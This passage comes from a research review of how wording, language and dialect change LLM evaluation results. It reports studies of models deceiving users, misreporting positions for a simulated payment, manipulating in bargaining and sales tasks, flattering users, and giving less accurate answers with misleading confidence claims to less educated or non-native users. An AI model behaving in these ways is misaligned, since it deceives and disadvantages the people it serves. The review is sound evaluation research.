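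Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of chance and wording separately for questions from an international survey of values. They ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds, and then ran 30 versions that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across wordings, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. A ratio above 1 means that the combined variation from chance and wording is larger than the differences between models that the survey is supposed to detect. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid combinations of model and question.

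Some studies avoid sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Messing points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, a one-word answer at temperature zero flips, while the share of "yes" answers over many samples barely changes. Such a flip is still an effect of wording, but the effect could be very small.

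### Other sources of error

Translation makes it harder to check that the meaning is unchanged. If a translator renders "prevents colds" with a phrase closer to "treats colds", the correct verdict may change, and the difference will look like an effect of language. Readers fluent in both languages can catch such errors. Using several independent translations of each item would also help to show how much the result depends on one translator's wording. Li and colleagues tested only English prompts, so their result does not extend to translation.

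Even within English, automatic checks can pass variants that seem to change the question. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one model to reword benchmark problems and another to confirm that the correct answer stayed the same. One of their examples asks for the total thickness of four books. A rewording turned the problem into a series of questions, and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, replied that it had too little information. This was scored as wrong, but the part of the rewording printed in the paper gives none of the thicknesses, so Phi-4 may have been right. When they changed the models used for rewording, checking and scoring, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong under at least one rewording fell from 46% to as little as 34%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. They did not compare the checks with human judgement.

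Forced one-word answers are easy to label but lose information. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer "yes" or "no" to the statement that innocent individuals need not fear state security measures. Its answer changed from "no" to "yes" when they paraphrased the statement, but replies in full sentences might have shown the same qualified view both times. The same word can also stand for different responses. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* asks models to endorse a user's choice between two options. It measures only agreement, because "no" can mean either disagreement or unwillingness to choose.

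Rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity too. When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when another model judged whether each written answer was correct, so most of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring.

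But style can sway judge models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models preferred replies with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with identical content in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two human annotators preferred the formatted replies in 57% of pairs on average. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that when researchers rewrote replies as stories, one safety judge's rate of passing unsafe replies as safe rose by 24 percentage points, while human labels hardly changed. This is a particular problem for studies of register, because if formal prompts get formal replies and casual prompts get casual ones, a judge may label the replies differently even when both give the same verdict.

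Comparing the judge's labels with human labels for each version of the prompt would expose this. Huang and colleagues validated their judge on 500 replies from different prompt versions and found 86.4% agreement. If the other 13.6% were independent errors, a model that behaved the same way on every version would still get an SPSS of 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or about 0.24. A judge probably repeats many of its errors across versions of an item, which would lower that figure. Using several judges also helps. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

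Finally, a score that subtracts the result for a neutral question depends on that question's wording. The models in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* agreed with three wordings of the neutral question 48%, 31% and 71% of the time. A model can therefore look more or less sycophantic even if its answers to the leading question don't change. Using several neutral wordings, or comparing two cues within the same sentence, reduces this dependence.

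### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Older evidence gave little reason to expect larger models to vary less across prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 result for Llama 2 chat models, in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version. More recent comparisons are more favourable to larger models, although they do not all agree.

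*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded how many percentage points accuracy fell under the worst alteration of each kind.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Paraphrase | Average of four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
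| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the steadiest overall, but GPT-5 did worse than the smaller Qwen model, perhaps because its reasoning was limited. Paraphrasing had little effect on the other models, perhaps partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of how much variance comes from wording as an upper bound.

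A model's skill at a task may affect its consistency more than its age or size does. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from six datasets under 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples and the temperature, among other things. They counted an answer as consistent only if it was the same under all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, which the models classified with 95% to 97% accuracy, 81% to 94% of answers were consistent, whereas random errors would have given 33% to 54%. Other factors also mattered, since on one reading-comprehension dataset gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. The study included no closed models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) did, and reports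 that strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly unanimous answers to rephrased yes/no questions, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split.

Thakur and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the best models are the most sensitive to wording. In their tests, gpt-oss-20b solved 94.8% of school mathematics problems in the original wording but only 38% in every wording tested. This pattern arises partly because a model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose, and because getting every variant right becomes harder as variants are added. Their problems had about 20 variants on average, and a model that failed 5% of wordings at random would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The result shows that errors are spread over many wordings, but not that strong models make more of them.

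All of these accuracy tests have a correct answer that a capable model can reach from any wording. Questions of taste or values have no correct answer, so greater skill may not make models steadier on them. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, GPT-4o's ratio of noise to signal exceeded 1 on six of ten questions. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures novelty in creative answers, compared its usual prompt with five paraphrases, using ten replies from each model to each paraphrase. Mistral Large 4's scores changed most, averaging 5.16 on the usual prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 depending on the paraphrase.

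## Honesty under rewording, dialect and change of language

A model can give a wrong answer without being dishonest. Suppose it tells a user that vitamin C prevents colds. It may have learned that error in training and would tell anyone the same thing. Or it may give the correct answer whenever nothing is at stake, and depart from it only for this user. In both cases it can sound certain or present the claim as a guess. Rewording a prompt can therefore independently affect whether the reply is true, whether it matches what the model believes, and how confident it sounds.

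Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually treat its answer to a neutral question as its belief. MASK, a benchmark with over 1,500 examples, takes this approach. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as first eliciting the model's belief, then testing whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. *Lies We Can See* (2026) adopts MASK's distinction between honesty, which is whether a model truthfully reports what it believes, and accuracy, which is whether those beliefs are correct.

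This method is weaker for studying the effects of wording, because its results can depend on how the neutral question is phrased. If the model answers a paraphrase of that question differently, an apparent lie may only reflect an unstable belief. MASK's labels are also disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between them and a judge model that read each whole conversation. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the judge often found lies in conversations that MASK had labelled honest. These disagreements matter more for deciding whether a particular answer is a lie than for comparing the average honesty of models.

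Confidence can also be measured in more than one way. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedges such as "might", abstentions such as "I don't know", and numerical ratings of certainty. Rewording "is" as "might be" keeps the same claim but may change how much a reader relies on it.

### Whether deceptive answers are less stable

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, had models choose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers wrote one set of dilemmas and adapted another from an existing dataset. They mainly tested six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer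 immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and they became more honest when they reasoned first.

Yuan and colleagues tested stability by paraphrasing each dilemma several times, varying the wording, the punctuation and the order of the two options. They then counted how often the model's original answer flipped, separately for honest and deceptive answers. They report that honest answers very rarely flipped, while a substantial portion of the deceptive answers became honest. The same pattern appeared when they sampled new replies to an unchanged prompt and when they added random noise to the model's activations. They conclude that deception is metastable, meaning that a small disturbance can dislodge it.

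Simple arithmetic could produce much of this difference. Let p be the probability that a model answers a given dilemma honestly under a randomly chosen wording. As with the sycophancy scores earlier, a flip in either direction has the same probability, p(1 − p), so the two kinds of flip should be equally common. But the flip rates divide them by groups of different sizes. If P is the average of p over all dilemmas,

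(flip rate of deceptive answers) / (flip rate of honest answers) = P / (1 − P).

A model that is honest 80% of the time would answer 800 out of 1,000 dilemmas honestly and 200 deceptively, a ratio of 4 to 1. If rewording flipped 60 answers in each direction, 7.5% of the honest answers would change, compared with 30% of the deceptive ones, and the total number of honest answers would still be 800. In a model that usually favoured deception, the honest answers would flip at the higher rate. The rarer answers look fragile partly because a larger share of them come from dilemmas where the model could easily have gone either way.

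The calculation assumes that the original wording does not differ systematically from the paraphrases. It also does not rule out that deceptive answers flip even more often than the ratio predicts. Showing that deception is inherently less stable would require comparing honest and deceptive answers that the model was equally likely to give.

Other evidence from Yuan and colleagues suggests that deception may well be less stable than honesty inside some models, though the effect is not uniform. They took pairs of reasoning texts that ended in the same recommendation and moved gradually from the activations at the end of one to those at the end of the other. For Gemma 3 12B, the probability of the recommended option stayed above one half along all 192 paths between honest pairs, but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive pairs. For Qwen 3 4B, it stayed above one half along every path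 in both groups, and a small difference appeared only after the researchers added noise.

The models also gave their final recommendations a probability above 0.9, but this doesn't rule out close calls, because that probability depends on the reasoning the model has just written. Another sample of reasoning could have led to the opposite recommendation with equal confidence.

The flips are limited evidence about honesty for two reasons. The models favoured whichever option came last, so some flips probably came from swapping the options rather than from rewording. The models were also advising people whether to deceive someone else, which is different from lying to the user. In one dilemma, the deceptive option is for a pregnant woman to conceal her pregnancy from a community that may ostracise her, and many honest people would recommend that. Still, the study gives a good reason not to conclude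 much from a single answer that recommends deception, since the same model may well recommend honesty when the question is reworded.

### Misreporting and manipulation under new wordings

*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) studies misreporting in small models that accept images as well as text. A picture or a sentence gives the model the position of a red circle on a number line from 0 to 20. The model then reports a number to a client, who cannot see the circle and will move to exactly that number. The prompt offers the model a simulated payment, which is highest if the client ends up three units to one side of the circle. If the circle is at 8 and the payment is highest to its right, the truthful report is 8 and the best-paid report is 11.

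With the original payment sentence, Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the best-paid number in all 120 text trials. Hasani Balyani then wrote five new versions of that sentence and tried each on two models, with the same 120 positions given as text and as images, for a total of 2,400 trials. The table shows how many of the 3B model's 120 reports exactly matched the best-paid number.

| How the sentence described the best-paid position | Text | Image |
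|---|---|---|
| 3 units to one side of where the circle truly is | 7 | 3 |
| The true coordinate plus or minus 3 | 120 | 105 |
| 3 units to one side of the actual coordinate | 68 | 7 |
| 3 units to one side of the true position | 101 | 25 |
| The true coordinate plus or minus 3, with the side also named | 120 | 104 |

The model misreported less often when it had to read the position from an image than when it was given the position in text. This finding held across the rewordings, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the five sentences. The overall rate of misreporting varied widely with the wording, from 6% to 100% in the text trials alone.

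When the sentence spelled out the sum, as the original sentence did, the model complied fully in text. This suggests that it sometimes failed to work out which number paid best under the other wordings. A lower count in the table is therefore not a sign of greater honesty, especially since a report that missed the best-paid number could be a mistake.

The larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reported the number that paid the most in all 1,200 trials, which made its behaviour perfectly invariant and never truthful. Both models may have read the payment sentence as an instruction, and Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent. But even when an earlier version of the prompt added that the client wanted the true position, three of the four models tested still misreported in every text trial.

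*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found steadier behaviour in six larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers placed the models in tasks where misleading someone could give them an advantage, and varied the instructions over five frames, from a demand for honesty to explicit permission to mislead. These frames differ in content, so a model may have good reason to behave differently under each. The researchers used a paraphrase check to test whether the differences in behaviour depended on the particular sentences used.

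They ran the check on two of their six tasks. In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, and a claim counts as manipulation if it exceeds the true value by more than 10%. In the sales task, a seller answers five factual questions about a product, and a program compares the answers with the product's specification. For every frame, Zaman and colleagues added one formal and one conversational wording to the original. They then measured how steeply manipulation changed across the frames:

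| Task | Slopes under the three sets of wordings | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.095, 0.092, 0.078 | 1.21 |
| Sales | 0.034, 0.031, 0.029 | 1.19 |

The study's main conclusions also held under each set of wordings. In bargaining, the penalty for lying affected manipulation more than the frame did. In sales, product quality affected it more than the frame did. The models' ranking by sensitivity to the frame stayed the same. The researchers had set a lenient standard in advance, allowing the largest slope to be four times the smallest, and the results were well within it. They held the size of the incentive and the difficulty of the task fixed during the check, so wording could matter more in other conditions. A model's behaviour can also change in individual scenarios while the slope remains stable.

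Changing the task had a much larger effect than changing the wording. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of five tasks by how much they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. Finding that a model is equally honest under many wordings of one task is therefore weak evidence about its honesty in another.

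### Honesty signals inside a model

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, it is natural to look for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. The hope is that a linear probe could recognise a dishonest answer however the user asked the question. The usual score for such a probe is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one dishonest example and one honest example at random, and let s be the score the probe assigns. Then, if no scores are tied,

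AUC = Pr[s(dishonest) > s(honest)].

An AUC of 1 means that the probe always ranks the dishonest example above the honest one, and guessing would score 0.5. At 0.55, the probe ranks 55 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then trained probes to tell the two versions' activations apart. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best probe for every model had an AUC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari also reworded 106 held-out questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating them into another language and back. On these, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

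Zolfaghari concludes that the signal depends heavily on the phrasing of the training questions. That may be right, but two other results in the paper don't fit this explanation well. For four of the models, the probes scored above 0.99 on MMLU, a set of exam questions on different subjects. A probe that relied on the phrasing of TruthfulQA should have failed there as well. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference, since each model's three scores were within 0.02 of each other. So some other feature of the paraphrase test might have caused the fall in scores. Scoring the same 106 questions in their original wording, by the same procedure, would help settle this.

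There is also some doubt about what the probes detected. Any extra training alters a model's activations. When Zolfaghari trained pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could still tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 or more. Further checks indicated that this trace of training was largely, but not entirely, separate from the supposed honesty signal. In addition, a model trained to give wrong answers may no longer hold the correct belief, so its activations need not resemble those of a model that knows the truth and conceals it.

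Results on instructed lies are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on English examples of a small Qwen model lying on instruction about capital cities. It detected such lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones. An honesty signal can evidently persist when the wording changes completely. But the probe might be responding to the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lied unprompted. Anyone using a probe as a lie detector should test it on paraphrases and on unprompted lies, and probes for evaluation awareness need similar checks.

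### Truth and confidence across languages

When a model is less accurate in one language than in another, missing knowledge and dishonesty can produce the same figures. Consider yes/no questions, and let q be the probability that the model's belief is correct and h the probability that it states its belief. If the two are independent,

accuracy = qh + (1 − q)(1 − h).

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with 95% accuracy in English, where it always says what it believes, and with 77% accuracy in another language. It might still be honest in that language but have correct beliefs only 77% of the time. Or its beliefs could be as accurate as in English, but it states them only 80% of the time and says the opposite otherwise, since 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but they need different remedies. The first calls for better training data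 in that language, and the second for a change in the model's behaviour.

To tell dishonesty from ignorance, researchers have to establish what the model believes in each language before testing whether it says so. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this for user questions that contain false premises. It measures both what a model knows in a language and whether the model resists the premise in that language. According to the paper, earlier comparisons of sycophancy across languages had not measured both.

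A model may read a question in one language and reason in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied these two languages separately for moral judgements in English and Chinese. Changing the reasoning language shifted the judgements about twice as much as changing the question language. If the same is true of honesty, a study that translates only the questions could miss much of the effect of language.

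*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) compared accuracy and expressed confidence in five languages. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered the same 7,494 MMLU questions in each language and were told to include a phrase such as "I think" or "it's definitely" in their answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 81% in English and between 76% and 78% in the other languages. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 67% in English, 46% in Japanese and 34% in German, even though its developer officially supports German and not Japanese. A lack of factual knowledge seems unlikely to explain why the model did worse in German than in Japanese, so the translations or the model's handling of the prompt may have contributed.

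GPT-4o's confidence varied more across languages than its accuracy did. It used phrases of strong certainty in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers, while in Japanese 59% of its phrases were weak ones like "I think". Of the answers that expressed strong certainty, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, which works out to about 5% of all English answers and 14% of all Mandarin answers. Mandarin speakers therefore met about three times as many confident errors as English speakers, although accuracy in the two languages differed by only 5 percentage points.

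These shares depend partly on the prompts, which contained equal numbers of certain and uncertain examples. They also broadly match how speakers of each language express certainty. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge by default, and that German and Mandarin speakers use more emphatic phrases. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. A literal translation of "I think" therefore doesn't convey the same degree of doubt. For a model to be equally honest about its uncertainty in every language, its phrasing should be equivariant, changing with the language so that readers get the same impression of how sure it is.

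### Users with less education or less English

Comparisons within one language make it easier to rule out missing knowledge. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and a set of science exams. The biographies varied the user's education, country and English proficiency, but the questions stayed the same. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when the user had little education or was not a native speaker of English. On the science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

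The models had answered the same questions more accurately without a biography, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the drop. Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one reply, it wrote that it could not give a confident answer because the terms seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village. If the model answered that question correctly for other users, its statement about its own confidence was misleading, which is closer to dishonesty than a wrong answer is.

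Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training data may contain prejudice against non-native speakers, and human raters who knew little about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed their misconceptions. Imitation may also have contributed, since some of Claude's replies mocked the user by copying broken English. The researchers acknowledge that the user biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may behave differently.

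Unlike a user's biography, dialect changes the wording of the question itself, so a model could treat every stated background equally and still misread a question in an unfamiliar dialect. *The Dialect Tax* found nearly identical representations for paired sentences, which suggests that models usually recover the meaning, but not that they then answer equally well. Romanou and colleagues' tests with typing errors show that recent models can still have trouble with non-standard text. To separate misunderstanding from unequal treatment, a researcher could have the model restate each dialect question in standard English before answering it. If the restatement were correct and the answer were still worse than for the standard version, misunderstanding would be an unlikely cause.

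## Sycophancy and the grammar of the user's request

A user who thinks vitamin C prevents colds can ask a model whether it does, tell the model that it does, or ask the model to confirm it. All three concern the same claim, but some reveal more than others about what the user believes and hopes to hear. Several recent experiments kept the claim fixed and changed the grammar around it. The grammar usually affected how readily models agreed, but more confident wording increased agreement in some constructions and reduced it in others.

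### Questions, statements and convictions

For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. GPT-5 also turned each question into ten claims. Two were plain statements, one affirming the idea and one denying it. The other eight presented the idea as a belief or a conviction, held by "I" or by "the user", in affirmative and negative versions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, on a scale from 0 to 15.

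Replies to claims scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Dubois and colleagues also estimated the effect of each form while allowing for differences between topics, models and graders. Their estimates are in log-odds, so a difference of d between two forms multiplies the odds of a reply scoring above any given level by e^d.

| Form of the prompt | Estimate | Odds compared with the row above |
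|---|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 | |
| Plain statement | −0.14 | 16 times |
| Belief | 0.72 | 2.4 times |
| Conviction | 0.82 | 1.1 times |

The jump in sycophancy from questions to statements may be partly due to the grading. A neutral question takes no side, so a reply has nothing to agree with excessively. The differences among the claims don't have this problem, since every claim takes a side. Dubois and colleagues describe these differences as an effect of increasing certainty, but beliefs and convictions scored almost the same, and "I believe al dente pasta is preferable" is, if anything, a weaker commitment than "Al dente pasta is preferable". Whether the prompt presents the claim as somebody's opinion may matter more than how sure that person is.

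One remedy is therefore to turn the claim back into a question before answering it. Dubois and colleagues compared this with telling the model not to be sycophantic. The instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by 46%. Having the model rewrite the claim as a question and then answer it cut them by 62%, and having a separate model do the rewriting cut them by 81%. The separate model probably helped because the answering model then received only the question. But if the rewriting left out the user's reasons for the opinion, the answering model would not see them. The test prompts contained no reasons, so the experiment could not detect this problem. Dubois and colleagues also warn that rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, and that some people have good reason to want reassurance.

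### First and third person

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared first-person and third-person opinions using MMLU exam questions, which have known answers. Seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters were given a wrong opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". They chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Wang and colleagues then took prompts in which a user claims some expertise and says "I believe", and reworded them to be about another person, ending in "they believe". All seven models were more sycophantic with the first-person prompts, by an average of 13.6%.

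This change of pronoun also changes who holds the opinion. Shapira and colleagues found that models follow an unsupported claim more often when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party, which would predict the same result. Dubois and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of grammar by comparing "I believe" with "the user believes", since both describe the same person. Their estimates were 0.88 and 0.66 respectively, so the odds of a higher score were only about 1.25 times as high in the first person. Rewriting "I" as "the user" therefore reduced sycophancy only slightly, and less than the plain instruction did.

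The user's claimed expertise had even less effect. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority changed the sycophancy rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model Wang and colleagues tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the three claimed levels of expertise largely overlapped.

Wang and colleagues also read a provisional answer from each of that model's 32 layers. In the early layers, the model favoured no answer strongly, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, it moved towards the user's answer if the prompt contained an opinion and towards the correct answer otherwise. The opinion apparently kept the model from settling on the correct answer in the first place. Exchanging activations between the two kinds of prompt at layer 32 raised or lowered sycophancy as expected. However, this is the last layer, so the exchange nearly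 replaces the answer itself and reveals little about where sycophancy starts.

### Degrees of commitment

A neutral question can be a poor baseline, as the grading problem above illustrates. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, do without one by comparing two opposite nudges. For an answer A, their score is

S = log₁₀ [(P(A | nudge towards A) + τ) / (P(A | nudge away from A) + τ)].

A score of 0 means the direction of the nudge makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model chooses A ten times as often when nudged towards it. The constant τ, set at one millionth, prevents division by zero.

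Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral judgements of Reddit posts, on choosing the better of two answers, and on contested debate questions. The nudges expressed low, medium or high certainty, with words such as "maybe", "probably" and "certainly". They were phrased as declaratives ("It's certainly A"), interrogatives ("Isn't it certainly A?") or imperatives ("Consider that it's certainly A").

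Most scores were positive and tended to rise with certainty. On the Reddit posts, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (a ratio of 3.3) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (a ratio of 1.3). Imperatives had the strongest effect. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two answers, its score for imperatives rose from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty, while its scores for interrogatives stayed near zero. Certainty may not explain all of that rise, because the low-certainty imperative was the only one that ended in "will you?"

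Some constructions had the opposite effect. In the same task, Llama's score for statements with a tag, such as "Certainly it's A, isn't it?", fell from 0.21 to 0.10 as certainty rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.97 for highly certain interrogatives on the debate questions, which means it gave the reference answer about nine times as often when nudged away from it as when nudged towards it.

Very high scores depend more on τ than on the model's behaviour. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, a ratio of more than 900,000. With 500 prompts, that implies the model chose A about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. If τ had been 0.01, the same replies would have scored about 2.

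### Tag questions in 106 models

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Tapan Parikh gives the most detailed evidence on tags. He asked 106 models, released over about four years, to advise on 20 decisions. Half were matters of taste, such as a cat's name, and half had larger consequences, such as which job offer to take. Each decision appeared in three wordings:

- one option named: "Is Luna the better choice?"
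- both options named: the same question, after the user has mentioned Luna and Willow
- approval: "Should I go with Luna?"

Each wording came with three cues. The neutral cue was the plain question, and the other two turned it into a statement with a tag, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about Luna in some prompts and Willow in others so that a model's preference for one name would cancel out. Each model replied four times to each prompt, giving 160 replies for each combination of wording and cue. The table shows the average percentage of replies that agreed, with differences in percentage points.

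| Wording | Neutral | "Right?" | "Maybe?" | "Right?" minus neutral | "Maybe?" minus "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option named | 48 | 41 | 68 | −7.1 | +27.3 |
| Both options named | 31 | 29 | 59 | −1.4 | +29.6 |
| Approval | 71 | 54 | 75 | −17.0 | +20.6 |

Under each wording, all but one to three models agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", possibly because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which a model could accept for both names. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is less open to that reading, and the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was smaller there, at 20.6 points. The ambiguity may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

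Later models tended to agree less often when the user added "right?" to a question instead of asking it neutrally. When the question named one option, "right?" made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. Among Claude models, the effect went from +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across six model families, the correlation between release order and the effect was −0.50. DeepSeek's models were the exception, since none of them agreed less often when the user added "right?".

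The resistance persisted when Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. Of the 49 models with a clearly negative effect, 48 still had one. But much of the extra agreement in older models disappeared, so it was partly a bias toward answering "yes". Newer models tend to be more capable, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of capability and age.

### What the newer models resist

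Newer models' resistance to tags such as "right?" did not extend to preferences stated without a tag. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than with the neutral question, and it was higher in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often with the settled preference. Reluctance to criticise a decision that seems too late to change may not explain this, because 15 of 17 resistant models still agreed at least as often as they did with the neutral question when the user was only "leaning toward" Luna.

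Replacing "right?" with "correct?" gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.89 across models. Replacing it with a stated preference gave a correlation of only 0.29. A confirmation tag and a stated preference both reveal which option the user wants, yet the resistant models responded to them in opposite ways. This suggests that they were reacting to the tag construction rather than to the user's preference.

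Parikh leaves open whether the reaction is a mere reflex. A model could reasonably judge that a user who adds "right?" wants confirmation, while a user who states a preference and then asks a full question wants advice. That judgement would produce the same yes/no answers as a learned habit of resisting tags. The answer "no" is also ambiguous, since a human coder read 24 of 47 longer replies that began with "no" as a refusal to choose or as "it depends".

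A good adviser might well become warier when someone fishes for agreement, but Parikh argues that this doesn't describe the models' behaviour, because they readily agreed with stated preferences and with tentative users, and because their resistance depended heavily on how he worded the neutral question. The evidence about tentative users seems strongest, since the sentences with "maybe?" and "right?" were otherwise identical.

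The neutral question matters because of some simple arithmetic. Let N be the rate of agreement with the neutral question and R the rate with "right?". Within a given model, R rose by only about 6 points for every 10-point rise in N. To a first approximation,

R = a + 0.6N, so R − N = a − 0.4N.

The difference therefore becomes more negative as N rises, even if a, the model's attitude to the tag, stays the same. The averages with one option named put a at about 12. With that value, the formula predicts an R of 31% with both options named and 55% for approval, close to the actual 29% and 54%. On these figures, the average model would appear to resist "right?" if the neutral question drew more than about 30% agreement, and to be swayed by it if the neutral question drew less.

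Testing a model with a single wording can be misleading. When both options were named, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 2% of neutral questions and none of the tagged ones, so there was almost no room for a drop that would show resistance. In the approval wording, it agreed with 59% of neutral questions and only 8% of tagged ones. The trend across generations also depends on the wording. It was clear when one option was named, but when both were named it came largely from the GPT models and from models that almost never agreed with the neutral question. In the approval wording, both old and new models tended to resist.

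Parikh also tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, from four openly published training pipelines: two OLMo models, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. After pretraining alone, none of the models distinguished "maybe?" from "right?" by more than chance. By the end of further training, "maybe?" drew 10 to 28 points more agreement than "right?" in all four. In the larger OLMo model, the effect of a stated preference grew from 19 to 42 points during preference tuning.

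No checkpoint showed detectable resistance to "right?". The preference for tentative users therefore seems to come from ordinary further training, while the resistance may come from an extra step that these pipelines lack, perhaps training against sycophancy. If developers used examples with confirmation tags in that training, their models might have learned to resist the tags without becoming less sycophantic in general. The checkpoints cannot confirm this, because none acquired the resistance.

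### Average sycophancy and sensitivity

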